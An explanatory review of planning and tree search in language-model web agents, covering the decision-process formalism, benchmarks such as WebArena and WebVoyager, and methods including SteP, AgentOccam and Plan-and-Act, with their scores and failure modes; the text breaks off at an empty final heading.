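# Planning and search in language-model web agents

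## How web agents work and what search means on a website

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out an instruction written in ordinary language, such as to buy an item, post a message or find out when a shop closes. Before language models, programs that browsed on a user's behalf followed fixed scripts, which a small change in a site's layout could break. A language model can interpret a page it has not seen before and choose a plausible next click. The language model in an agent is called its base model. An ordinary program fetches pages, fills in the model's prompt and carries out the clicks.

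In the simplest design, the base model reads the current page and names one action, which the program executes at once. This is called single-pass action generation, and an agent that uses it is a step-by-step agent (papers also call such agents reactive, greedy or one-way). The agent doesn't try alternatives and has no built-in way to go back if the action turns out badly. Since 2024, researchers have tried to add search, so that the program explores several possible courses of action before committing to one, as chess and Go programs have long done.

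### One instruction through the loop

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for web agents, includes the instruction "Buy the least expensive red blanket from the 'Blankets & Throws' category." For this task, the agent works in a copy of an online shop.

The surrounding program first converts the page into a form the model can process. One common form is the accessibility tree, a compact outline that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. It lists each element's role (link, button, text box), text and properties, and omits most of the underlying code. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark on which VisualWebArena builds, also puts a number in front of every element. The agent can then press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582 with the command "click" and that number. The other common form is a screenshot on which a script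 has drawn a numbered box around everything clickable. The image matters when shopping for a blanket, for example, because a shop may show the colour only in a photograph. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the VisualWebArena tasks with the accessibility tree alone, while GPT-4V, its version with vision, completed 16.37% with marked screenshots and image captions.

The agent then calls the model with a prompt that contains the instruction, the current page, the permitted actions and some record of what has happened so far. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) kept all past thoughts and actions but only the three most recent page observations, because too many old pages can confuse the model. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then chooses one action from a short list. VisualWebArena has twelve actions: click, hover, type, press a key, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, go to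 an address, go back, go forward, scroll, and stop, which ends the attempt and can include an answer.

In a good run on the blanket task, the agent might open the category, sort it by price, scroll to the first red blanket, open it, choose the colour, add it to the cart, check out and stop. After each action the browser shows a new page and the loop starts again. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. A wrong click early in a trajectory can spoil everything that follows.

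### The task as a decision process

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that sees only part of the world it acts in. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Koh and colleagues write the environment as E = (S, A, Ω, T) and add a reward function R.

S is the set of states. A state is everything that determines what the site does next, including the page in the browser and the cart contents, stock level and past orders stored in a database on the shop's server. Ω is the set of observations, and an observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. A is the set of actions, the twelve above with their arguments. T: S × A → S is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state. It is deterministic,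 so the same click in the same state always has the same result. R: S × A → {0, 1} is the reward function, which equals 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. To check this in the blanket task, a program opens the most recent order and looks for one product code and the word "Red".

A step-by-step agent computes its next action as aₜ = M(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I), where M is the base model, I is the instruction, and oᵢ and aᵢ are the observation and action at step i.

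Some papers don't distinguish state from observation. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026), for example, represents the state of the page by its accessibility tree. This does little harm when an agent only moves forward, but it matters a good deal for search, because an agent that returns to an identical-looking page may not have returned to the same state. If the agent puts a blanket in the cart and goes back to the category list, the list may look exactly as it did before, even though the cart has changed.

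The 0/1 reward also gives no partial credit. In an example from Shahnovsky and Dror, an agent that must list five reviews and finds four scores the same as an agent that finds none. The reward arrives only at the end, from a checker that the agent normally cannot consult, so a search has to produce its own scores during the task.

### A search over four pages

Tree search explores several action sequences from a state and keeps the branches that look best. On the blanket shop's category page (A), for example, the base model might propose two actions. One opens the first red blanket in the list (page B), and the other sorts the list by price (page C). Clicking the first red blanket on C leads to page D, which shows the cheapest red blanket.

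The program clicks through to B and passes it to a value function, a procedure (usually a prompted model) that scores how promising a state is. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) defines this score as an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the expected reward. It is computed from the instruction and the observations so far because the agent cannot observe the true state. Page B shows a red blanket but no evidence that it is the cheapest, so it might get 0.3. To look at C, the program must first return to A. Restoring an earlier state to try a different action is called backtracking, or rollback. C, with the cheapest items at the top, gets 0.6.

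B and C now make up the frontier, the discovered but unexplored options from which the search picks its next one. It picks C, which has the higher score, clicks through to D, and scores D 0.9. If the program's rule is to stop at 0.9, the search ends without exploring anything beyond B, and the agent commits to the path from A through C to D.

Three settings limit such a search. Depth is how many steps ahead it looks, which is two here. The branching factor is how many actions it tries from each state, which is two at A. The search budget is the maximum number of states it may expand, and this search expanded only A and C.

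Lookahead is the broader term for estimating what an action will lead to before committing to it. The agent did this by trial when it visited B and C. It could also simulate an action with a world model, which predicts what a page will become after the action. The world model could describe C without any click, and the value function could score the description. Simulation changes nothing on the site, and the agent doesn't have to go back afterward, but the prediction can be wrong, for instance if the shop's sort button ignores discounts.

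A step-by-step agent in the same shop might open B, see a red blanket and buy it. It might also go back, since that is one of its available actions, but no program keeps track of the options it hasn't tried. Shahnovsky and Dror class step-by-step agents as a kind of breadth-first search because the model implicitly weighs all the immediate options at each page. The label fits only loosely, because a real breadth-first search would visit both B and C before going any deeper, while the step-by-step agent visits one and, unless it goes back, never learns what was on the other.

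### What makes websites hard to search

A chess program can put the pieces back, and it knows every legal move. Websites offer neither convenience.

Backtracking is difficult partly because some of the website's data is hidden on the server. If the search puts blanket B in the cart while testing that branch, the browser's back button changes the page on screen but not the cart, and the final order may contain two blankets. The back button may also discard the page's scroll position and any text already typed, as Koh and colleagues note in the tree-search paper.

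Pages also change between visits. He et al. ran their agent on public websites and had to cope with floating advertisements, pop-up windows and constant updates. A blanket can sell out, or its price can rise, after a search scores a page and before it returns there. The transition function is then no longer deterministic from the agent's perspective, and the old score may be based on content that has since changed.

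A web page also offers too many possible actions to try them all. A shop page can have a hundred links, and the "type" action accepts any text. The base model therefore proposes a handful of candidates for the search to consider, but the number of states still grows fast. With five actions per state, a full tree five steps deep has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 states below its root. Koh and colleagues set depth and branching factor to five in their tree search and allowed it to expand at most 20 states per search. Because the search covers so little of the tree, the result depends heavily on which actions the base model proposes and which pages the value function ranks first.

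The hardest obstacle is irreversible actions (some papers call them destructive), such as placing an order, which change the site in ways that going back can't undo. The blanket task requires one. If a search tries "place order" first on B and later on D, it places two orders. The checker looks only at the latest order, so the run could count as a success even though the customer pays for two blankets.

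An agent's mistakes matter far less in a sandbox, which is a self-hosted copy of a website that can be reset. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that return their sites to a fixed starting state, so undoing an accidental order only takes time. On a live site, which is a real public website, orders are real and there is no reset. Much of the evidence for tree search comes from sandboxes.

### Six test sets

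WebArena is the oldest of the six benchmarks that recur in this literature, three of them sandboxed and three live. It has 812 tasks, built from 241 templates, on working copies of a shop, a Reddit-like forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a shop's administration pages, with a map and a copy of Wikipedia as aids. For tasks that ask for information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference by exact match, by looking for required phrases, or by asking a language model whether the two mean the same. For tasks that ask the agent to reach a page or change something, a small program inspects the page or the database. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should say so. Graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.41%.

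VisualWebArena applies the same approach to 910 tasks that require interpreting images, on the shop, the forum and a classified ads site. About a quarter of the instructions include a picture. Some checkers use a vision model to answer questions, such as whether the shirt on the wish list is green. People solved 88.7% of a sample of the tasks.

*VisualAgentBench* (2024), a wider benchmark for models that process images, introduced WebArena-Lite for its web section. WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 WebArena tasks that leaves out tasks spanning several websites and corrects implausible conditions.

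WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, has 643 tasks on 15 public sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable reference answer. For the rest, several answers may be right, or the right answer may change, as with flight prices. A human judge therefore looks at the agent's screenshots and actions and decides whether it completed the task. When GPT-4V was used as the judge, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time.

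*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, a set of 542 tasks, 104 of them for testing. It derives from Mind2Web, an earlier collection of recorded browsing on saved pages. An agent succeeds if it completes every key node, meaning a step that any route to the goal must include. For a request to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, the key nodes are reaching the page of coming films, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity, in whatever order the site allows.

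Online-Mind2Web is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Illusion of Progress?* after checking 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and finding that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Human annotators decide whether an agent has completed a task. An automatic judge, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It agrees with the annotators about 85% of the time.

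### Why scores on different subsets do not compare

A fair test of search compares the same base model with and without search, using the same tasks and the same checker. Comparisons between separate papers rarely meet these conditions, even when both papers report results on WebArena.

The choice of tasks can change a score as much as a new method does. In the tree-search paper, the same GPT-4o agent without search completed 18.9% of all 910 VisualWebArena tasks and 24.5% of a 200-task subset, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Adding search raised the score on the full set to 26.4%, a gain of 7.5 points (39.7% in relative terms). Scores can differ more between benchmarks. Xue and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude agent that types one Google query and opens a result. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

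Benchmarks that are nominally the same can also differ in their tasks and checkers. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project on open computer-use agents, dropped 11 tasks from WebArena-Lite and revised the instructions and checkers of the other 154. *WebArena Verified* keeps all 812 WebArena tasks but clarifies ambiguous instructions and repairs faulty checkers. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of a common interface for web access, could run only 789 of those tasks because the Wikipedia data would not download.

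The checkers also make mistakes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed a GPT-5.5 agent's failed runs by hand. They found that the automatic checker had rejected some successful runs, often over the format of an answer, which lowered the agent's score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points depending on the setting. They reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the score. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. For example, a phrase-matching checker will pass an answer that lists the right price among several wrong ones. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, tightened that kind of check, relaxed exact matching and corrected 71 task labels before giving its WebArena result.

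Changes left over from earlier tasks can also distort a run. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that older sandboxes carry an agent's changes over from one task to the next. Their newer sandbox resets every application before each task. On live sites, the pages themselves change. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the WebVoyager test set, also found ambiguous tasks and test procedures that varied.

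Even on the same tasks, an agent's score depends on both the base model and the program around it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web inside two agent programs. The model scored 40.0% with Browser-Use, at a cost of about $1,577, and 36.7% with SeeAct, at a cost of about $246.

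## Step-by-step agents: one prompted action at a time on WebArena

The program around a base model affects performance even without search. In 2023 and 2024, the success rate of step-by-step agents built on GPT-4 models rose from about 14% to 43% on WebArena. Most of that rise came from changes to the instructions, the page format and the list of permitted actions. Any claimed benefit of search has to be compared with the gains from these changes.

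### Reasoning, then one action

These agents build on two prompting techniques from 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that a model given a few worked examples with intermediate steps writes out similar steps before its own answer. With eight such examples, Google's large model PaLM 540B set a record on a test of maths word problems. Because the model works only from its own text, it has no outside information to correct a false premise.

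*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined this kind of reasoning with actions. It enlarges the set of actions A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation. The program appends it to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where it can influence later steps. A trajectory therefore repeats the sequence of thought, action and observation. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, PaLM 540B bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% when the prompt left out the thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

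It isn't clear how much of ReAct's advantage comes from the reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's performance on AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could lower performance. On WebArena, the effect of reasoning also seems modest. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 6.41% to 8.75%, and from 5.10% to 6.16% under a slightly different instruction.

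### What the prompt contains and what the program discards

The prompt for WebArena's baseline agent begins with a fixed message that describes the browser, lists the permitted actions and sets rules, such as issuing one action at a time. Two worked examples follow. In one, the page shows a fax machine at $279.49, the objective is to find its price, and the sample reply contains a few sentences of reasoning before stopping with that figure. The rest of the prompt contains the current page's accessibility tree and address, the open tabs, the objective and the previous action.

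The program carries only the action from the model's reply into the next prompt. It drops the reasoning, the page the agent has just left and every earlier action. The agent therefore computes aₜ = M(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, I), although the general formula for the decision process would let it use the whole history.

The original ReAct agents kept everything in the prompt, but web pages are long. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured an average of about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) for a page in this format. Thirty pages, one for each step that Zhou and colleagues allowed, come to about 66,000 tokens, far more than GPT-4 could take in mid-2023. Dropping earlier pages saves space, but an agent comparing two products no longer has the first price in its prompt when it reaches the second page, and it can't tell from its prompt whether it has visited a page before.

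### How errors accumulate

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the attempt, then an attempt of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, five-step attempts succeed 77% of the time, 17-step attempts about 42% and 30-step attempts about 21%. At p = 0.99, 17-step attempts succeed 84% of the time. Koh and colleagues give this compounding as a reason for tree search, since a step-by-step agent can't easily recover from an action that leads to a bad state.

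The formula is only a rough guide, partly because agents can repair some errors. A wrong click on a product adds one step if the agent notices and goes back. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the effective p rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and a 17-step task succeeds about 65% of the time.

Errors are also correlated. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of tasks and gets every step wrong on those, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average accuracy per step would be 95%, and it would complete 95% of tasks however long they are. Correlation can also make repair less likely, because a model that misreads the instruction when it chooses a link will probably misread it again when it checks the result.

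In Koh and colleagues' tests on VisualWebArena, GPT-4o without search completed 34.2% of the tasks that a person could do in three actions or fewer, 12.7% of those needing four to nine, and 10.2% of those needing ten or more. Success fell with task length, but much less steeply than it would if every step had the same probability of success, p. A 34.2% success rate over three steps implies that p is about 0.70, so ten steps should succeed less than 3% of the time. However, the length labels are human estimates, and the agent could take only five actions, so the "long" tasks it completed must have had shorter routes.

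In the same paper, a GPT-4o agent completed 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks with up to 30 actions and 18.9% with up to five. On WebArena, it completed 13.1% with up to 30 actions and 15.0% with up to five. The 30-action and five-action results come from separate experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little. But 25 more actions should have helped substantially if the agent regularly recovered from its mistakes, and they made almost no difference.

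### The early failures

Step-by-step agents built on earlier base models scored 13% to 15% on WebArena, while people scored 78%. Newer base models do far better, but researchers recorded the earlier agents' failures in some detail.

In many runs, the agent gave up too soon. Zhou and colleagues at first told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Deleting that instruction raised its success on feasible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02%, but cut the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 77.78% to 44.44%. In a VisualWebArena task, Koh and colleagues asked for the red product in the second row of a page. Agents clicked on a blue tablecloth in the first row, found no option to order it in red and gave up.

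Other runs continued until the agent ran out of steps. In one, a GPT-4 agent had to search for "DMV area", the region around Washington, D.C. It typed the phrase into the search field. The next prompt showed the phrase in the field and listed the typing as the previous action, but the model issued the same command again and repeated it until the run ended. This happened partly because an action that changes nothing on the page leads to almost the same prompt as before, so the model is likely to give the same reply. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a cause is the models' training on dialogue, where small differences in wording rarely matter.

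Agents also undid their own work. Koh and colleagues describe a shopping task that asks the agent to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to the comparison list. The agent added the first can, then returned to the homepage at its third step and never reached the second. With search, the same GPT-4o model backed out of failed paths, typed a new query and added both cans.

### SteP: a library of instructions

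Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), in *SteP*, improved on the early scores by giving the model better instructions. They wrote 14 prompts, which they call policies, each with directions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as searching a list. The program keeps the active policies on a stack, and at every step the policy on top does one of three things:

- It issues a browser action, and the program adds the result to that policy's own history.
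- It calls another policy, which starts with an empty history on top of the stack.
- It finishes and hands its result to the policy below.

To find all of a user's commits (saved code changes) on GitLab, for example, the list-searching policy goes through every repository and calls a new copy of itself to search the commits in each.

SteP completed 33.5% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 14.9% for earlier GPT-4 agents. When Sodhi and colleagues put the instructions and examples in one prompt instead of dividing them among separate prompts, the agent completed 20% of tasks with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 23% with 8,000. The longer prompt did worse on some kinds of task, which they attributed to the model attending less well to a long list of instructions. SteP also used fewer tokens per successful attempt, averaging 22,700 against 52,000 for the longer single prompt.

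SteP's weakness is that people have to write its policies. Sodhi and colleagues designed the 14 policies by grouping WebArena's own tasks, and the policies cover at least 50 of its 170 task types, so part of the score reflects human knowledge of the test. For example, one instruction tells the agent that it must open the "Alphabetical" list to see every forum on the forum site. When Yang and colleagues later combined SteP's policies with their own agent, this instruction made the agent keep leaving a page that already showed the right forum and look for a fuller list.

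### AgentOccam: a different view of the page

Yang and colleagues kept one model call per step and changed what the model receives and which actions it may take, without writing instructions for particular sites. Their theory was that language models learn mostly from static text and have little experience of hovering, scrolling or switching tabs. They added the changes one at a time and ran all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4 Turbo after each. In the table, every row includes the changes above it.

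| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Page tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain WebArena agent | 16.5% | 6.2 | 2,210 |
| Fewer kinds of action | 25.9% | 13.3 | 1,652 |
| No scrolling, whole page supplied | 31.7% | 12.7 | 3,376 |
| Shorter page text | 37.1% | 12.0 | 2,891 |
| Relevant parts of earlier pages kept | 38.2% | 8.6 | 3,051 |
| Actions for editing a plan | 43.1% | 9.0 | 2,931 |

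Yang and colleagues got their largest gain, 9.4 percentage points, from removing actions. They removed hovering, key combinations, tab switching and jumping to a typed address, and added an action for taking notes and, for tasks across several sites, one for returning to the home page. Attempts became twice as long, with three times as many clicks, which they interpreted as more effective exploration. They then removed scrolling because agents scrolled up and down aimlessly when the link they needed wasn't in view. Agents now received the whole page at once, which doubled its length in tokens. The next change partly offset this increase by merging duplicate labels and converting tables to a compact text format.

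The fifth version restored some memory. With each action, the model also lists the page elements it considers important. The program carries those elements forward, along with their neighbours in the page's structure, and drops the rest. The success rate rose by only 1.1 points, but the average attempt fell from 12.0 steps to 8.6 because the agent repeated itself less.

The last version added two actions, "branch" and "prune", which let the model write subgoals into a plan or abandon one that isn't working. The tree is a text outline in the prompt, and pruning doesn't restore an earlier state of the website, so this is tree search in name only. The agent has to navigate back itself, and its use of the back action rose from 94 times to 339. The model called "branch" and "prune" only 81 times across the 812 tasks, while the success rate rose by the equivalent of about 40 tasks. So few calls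 probably don't explain the whole gain. The new instructions may have changed the agent's behaviour in other ways, and Yang and colleagues note that its behaviour varies a lot.

AgentOccam's final 43.1% is more than twice the 19.2% of Koh and colleagues' tree-search agent. The two papers used different base models and step limits, and Yang and colleagues had also corrected some of WebArena's checkers, so the gap overstates AgentOccam's advantage. Another search agent from the same months, WebPilot, reported 37.2% with GPT-4o. In Koh and colleagues' own paper, search added 4.2 points to their baseline. AgentOccam's changes added 26.6 points to a plain agent that Yang and colleagues ran with the same model, sites and corrected checkers. They also reran SteP under those conditions, and it scored 33.3%. As Koh and colleagues point out, the two approaches are compatible, and search could in principle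 run on top of a better page format.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model lists every action that seems suitable and a second GPT-4 Turbo call acts as a judge and picks one. The judge raised the score by 2.6 points to 45.7%, a gain of about 21 tasks. It helped where the agent had been hasty. When asked to post in the most suitable forum, the plain agent tended to take one from the first list it saw, while the version with a judge searched by keyword or went through the full list first. However, the judge chooses without information about where the actions lead, because the program executes only the one it picks.

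Later tests support AgentOccam more than SteP. In *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the agents on 630 WebArena tasks. With a Claude model, AgentOccam completed 46% of them, against 31% for a plain Claude agent. With GPT-4o, it completed 41%. SteP with GPT-4o completed 32%, only slightly above the 28% of a plain WebArena agent, and the 95% confidence intervals of those two scores overlap. AgentOccam's advantage was small on live websites. In Yang and colleagues' test on 129 WebVoyager tasks, it scored 54.3%, three tasks more than Agent-E (51.9%), which has a separate planning module.

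### Which failures a better prompt repairs

Newer models still fail in some of the same ways as older ones. Gan and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 102 failed WebArena-Lite runs by GPT-5.5. In the largest group, 32 runs, the agent scrolled back and forth, a problem that Yang and colleagues had addressed in 2024 by removing the scroll action. The agent answered too early in 13 runs, wrote actions in an invalid format in nine, and left a form or an edit incomplete in eight. The program running the agent can address all of these without returning to an earlier state, by detecting loops, rejecting malformed actions, and checking that the agent has saved its changes before it stops. However, knowing how a run failed doesn't always show how to fix it. For example, an agent that scrolls endlessly because it is on the wrong page needs a way off that page as well as a loop detector.

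Agents sometimes reach the right page and still fail the task. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent, run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that finds its routes in a stored graph of the site. In 58.7% of its failures on WebArena, it reached the right page but gave a wrong answer, used the wrong format, missed a condition or misjudged whether it had finished. Only 12.4% came from choosing the wrong destination. An agent without the graph would get lost more often, so a smaller share of its failures would happen on the right page. In those cases, exploring more pages helps only if the procedure that scores the pages can also detect a wrong answer.

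Letting an agent go back is easier to justify when an early choice commits it to a bad path. Yang and colleagues observed this in the forum task, where an agent that had picked a poor forum tended to get stuck there. Kerboua and colleagues saw something similar across eight recent models on WebArena-Pro. Agents could search repeatedly for the wrong item until they ran out of actions, and failed runs clustered at the 50-step limit.

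Other choices can't be made from the current page alone, because the agent has to see what an action leads to. Koh and colleagues describe a classifieds task in which the agent must find the post that contains a particular image. The agent failed when it took the model's first suggestion at every step, but succeeded when it used search to open several options and look at the results. A judge that compares candidate clicks before any of them happens may have no basis for choosing between them.

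Another WebArena task asks the agent to draft an email to a shop's owner through the contact form, and the checker looks for the text in the unsent form. Yang and colleagues found that every capable agent they tested sent the email unless its prompt said not to. SteP's prompt tells the agent not to press the submit button, and SteP does well on this task. Search can't replace this instruction, because trying the button on any branch would send the message.

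## Agents that write a plan before acting

Some web agents write out a full plan before acting and refer to it as they work, instead of deciding the route one click at a time. The plan should keep the agent on the original task over many steps and make it less likely to follow the first link that looks relevant. But the model has to write the plan before it has seen most of the pages involved, and designs differ in how freely the agent may revise it later.

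### A complete plan at the start

Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no web agent that planned purely in advance, so they built one. Before the agent acts, GPT-4o-mini receives the instruction and the starting page's address and accessibility tree. It writes a numbered plan, giving a short reason and a type of action (click, type, scroll) for each step. The agent then runs the usual loop of one action per page, with the plan included in every prompt to keep the model focused on the original goal.

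In practice, the agent works step by step with a fixed outline in its prompt. The model's instructions are to follow the plan but "always adapt to new information from observations". The formal description is stricter, requiring the agent to follow the planned sequence and to fail or replan completely if a page differs from what the plan expected.

Shahnovsky and Dror compared a planning agent with a step-by-step agent on all 812 WebArena tasks, using the same model and a limit of 30 steps. The step-by-step agent completed 38.41% of the tasks and the planning agent 36.29%, a difference of about 17 tasks. They set the model's temperature to 1.0, which makes its output highly random, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

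The overall scores of 36% and 38% are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues measured 16.5% for a plain WebArena agent on the larger GPT-4 Turbo, and Shahnovsky and Dror's changes to the prompt, mainly its order and a worked example, seem too small to account for more than double that score. Their breakdown by site lists no rate above 13% for either agent, which can't average out to 36% or 38%. Their suggestion that advance planning helps on uniformly laid-out shops and forums rests on that breakdown.

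The researchers completed 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded every step, so that they could compare the agents' behaviour as well as their results. They left out the other 18 tasks because they weren't sure how to do them. They then defined five metrics, on which higher scores are better, and used a language model to judge whether two steps meant the same thing.

| Metric | What it measures | Step-by-step | Full plan |
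|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Share of the human's steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Recovery | Share of departures from the human route after which the agent rejoined it | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness | 100% minus the share of actions that repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
| Partial success | Share of the required items in the final answer, on tasks that ask for several | 22% | 12% |
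| Element accuracy | Share of steps where the executed action matched the one the model had announced | 82% | 89% |

The planning agent's best result is its 89% element accuracy, but this metric is a poor measure of planning because an agent could score 100% while clicking on the wrong things throughout. The metric detects cases where the model says it will scroll but the program does nothing because the command was in the wrong format.

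Step success has the opposite problem, because it compares the agent with a single human route. Even on the tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps, so some of the unmatched steps can't have been necessary. The number of steps is easier to interpret. On average, people took 7.9 steps, the step-by-step agent 15.0 and the planning agent 20.2. Some of the planning agent's extra steps were instructions to note down information that was already on the screen.

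### Planning as a form of search

Shahnovsky and Dror compare step-by-step agents to breadth-first search, tree-search agents to best-first search, and agents with a full plan to depth-first search. One way to test these comparisons is to check what each agent does with the options it doesn't take. Breadth-first search queues them to visit later, best-first search keeps them in a scored frontier, and depth-first search returns to the most recent one when its current path ends.

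The match with best-first search holds, since Koh and colleagues' tree-search agent always expands the highest-scoring state in its frontier.

A step-by-step agent has no queue, and Shahnovsky and Dror describe it as discarding the alternatives. Among classical search methods, it probably most resembles hill climbing, which moves to the best-looking neighbouring state and keeps no record of the others. But hill climbing normally evaluates the neighbouring states directly, while a web agent has to guess from a link's text what lies behind it.

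An agent with a full plan resembles depth-first search in that it pursues a single line of action to the end. Unlike depth-first search, it has no list of untried options and no earlier branching point to return to if that line fails. The model also writes the plan in one pass, without exploring other routes, so the agent is executing a path rather than searching for one.

The step-by-step agent differs from the planning agent in committing to one action at a time instead of a whole sequence. Shahnovsky and Dror's experiment compares only these two agents. It has no tree-search agent, so it can't show whether the type of search matters.

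### How a fixed plan breaks

A plan can fail because it relies on a control that doesn't exist. In *WebUncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to find a highly rated book from 2024 on Amazon. Its plan is to select 2024 in a "Publication Year" filter, but the sidebar has no such filter. Every later step depends on the filtered list, so an agent that sticks to the plan can't continue.

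A pop-up can interrupt a plan without making the remaining steps wrong. Suppose an agent plans to open the blanket category, sort by price and open the first red blanket, but a newsletter window covers the page after the first step. If the agent can only execute the plan, it will try to click a sort button it can't reach. If it can insert an action to close the window, it can then continue with the original plan.

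The third kind of failure produces no error. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. In Shahnovsky and Dror's example, the plan is to fill in both places, click "Go" and note the walking time. It omits switching the travel mode to "Foot", which a person does after seeing that the form is set to something else. The model wrote the plan from the starting page, before the directions form had opened. An agent that follows this plan gets a plausible time for the wrong mode of travel.

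### Plan-and-Act: a new plan after every action

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A planner writes high-level steps, and an executor turns them into clicks and typing. For the instruction "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor carries out the first step by clicking a particular link.

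In the full version, the planner writes a new plan after every action, based on the current page, the earlier plans and the actions so far. For example, once the Contributors page is open, the new plan can name the person to follow. The plan therefore also carries forward facts from pages that the program has dropped from the prompt.

In one of their examples, the agent has to find out how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The first plan has seven steps, starting with a search for libraries at CMU and a review of the results. The map site returns no results for "Library at CMU", so the planner changes the search to "Library near CMU". With a fixed plan, the executor would have gone on to review an empty list. However, the last step of the revised plan is to report the closest library, not the walking time the user wanted.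 The planner might correct this after the next action, but each rewrite is another chance to lose track of the goal.

Erdogan and colleagues argue that language models plan poorly on websites they don't know. The researchers therefore trained both a planner and a model to carry out its plans, starting from the open model Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote new instructions modelled on WebArena-Lite's training tasks, an existing web agent attempted them, and another model kept the attempts it judged successful. GPT-4o then wrote a plan from each of these attempts and recorded which clicks belonged to which step, so the plans were based on routes that exist on the sites.

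A successful attempt supplies about eight training examples for the executor, one per action, but only one for the planner. To get more plans, Erdogan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10,000 new pairs of instructions and plans in the style of the existing ones. They then added 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the planner had failed in a validation set. Generating all 15,000 took less than an hour because it needed no browser.

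They tested each stage on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, where one task is worth 0.61 percentage points.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.42% | 20.60% |
| Plans from synthetic attempts added | 24.24% | 30.30% |
| 10,000 synthetic plans added | 27.10% | 39.40% |
| 5,000 targeted plans added | 29.63% | 43.63% |
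| New plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
| Written reasoning before each plan and action | not tested | 57.58% |

Adding an untrained planner lowered the trained executor's score by 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues think that poor plans confused the executor, which already had some competence on these sites. The trained executor did better with a planner than without one only after the planner was trained on the 10,000 synthetic plans. The best planner with fixed plans raised the score by 6.7 points, or 11 tasks, which is a small difference on a test of this size.

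Replanning added another 10.3 points with the trained executor and 14.6 with the untrained one, so the evidence for it is stronger. Part of that gain may come from the planner's extra training on replanning examples at this stage. The planner had also trained on tasks from the test sites, so the scores partly reflect knowledge of those sites' menus.

On the full WebArena set, the trained Llama agent completed 45.7% of tasks, the same as AgentOccam with a judge, which used GPT-4 Turbo without further training. A version built on QwQ-32B, another open model, reached 48.15%. WebVoyager uses live sites and has no training tasks, so Erdogan and colleagues trained a separate QwQ-32B agent for it on 1,500 newly collected attempts and 10,000 new synthetic plans. This agent scored 81.36%, compared with 73.1% for Agent-E.

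### StructuredAgent: repairing the part that failed

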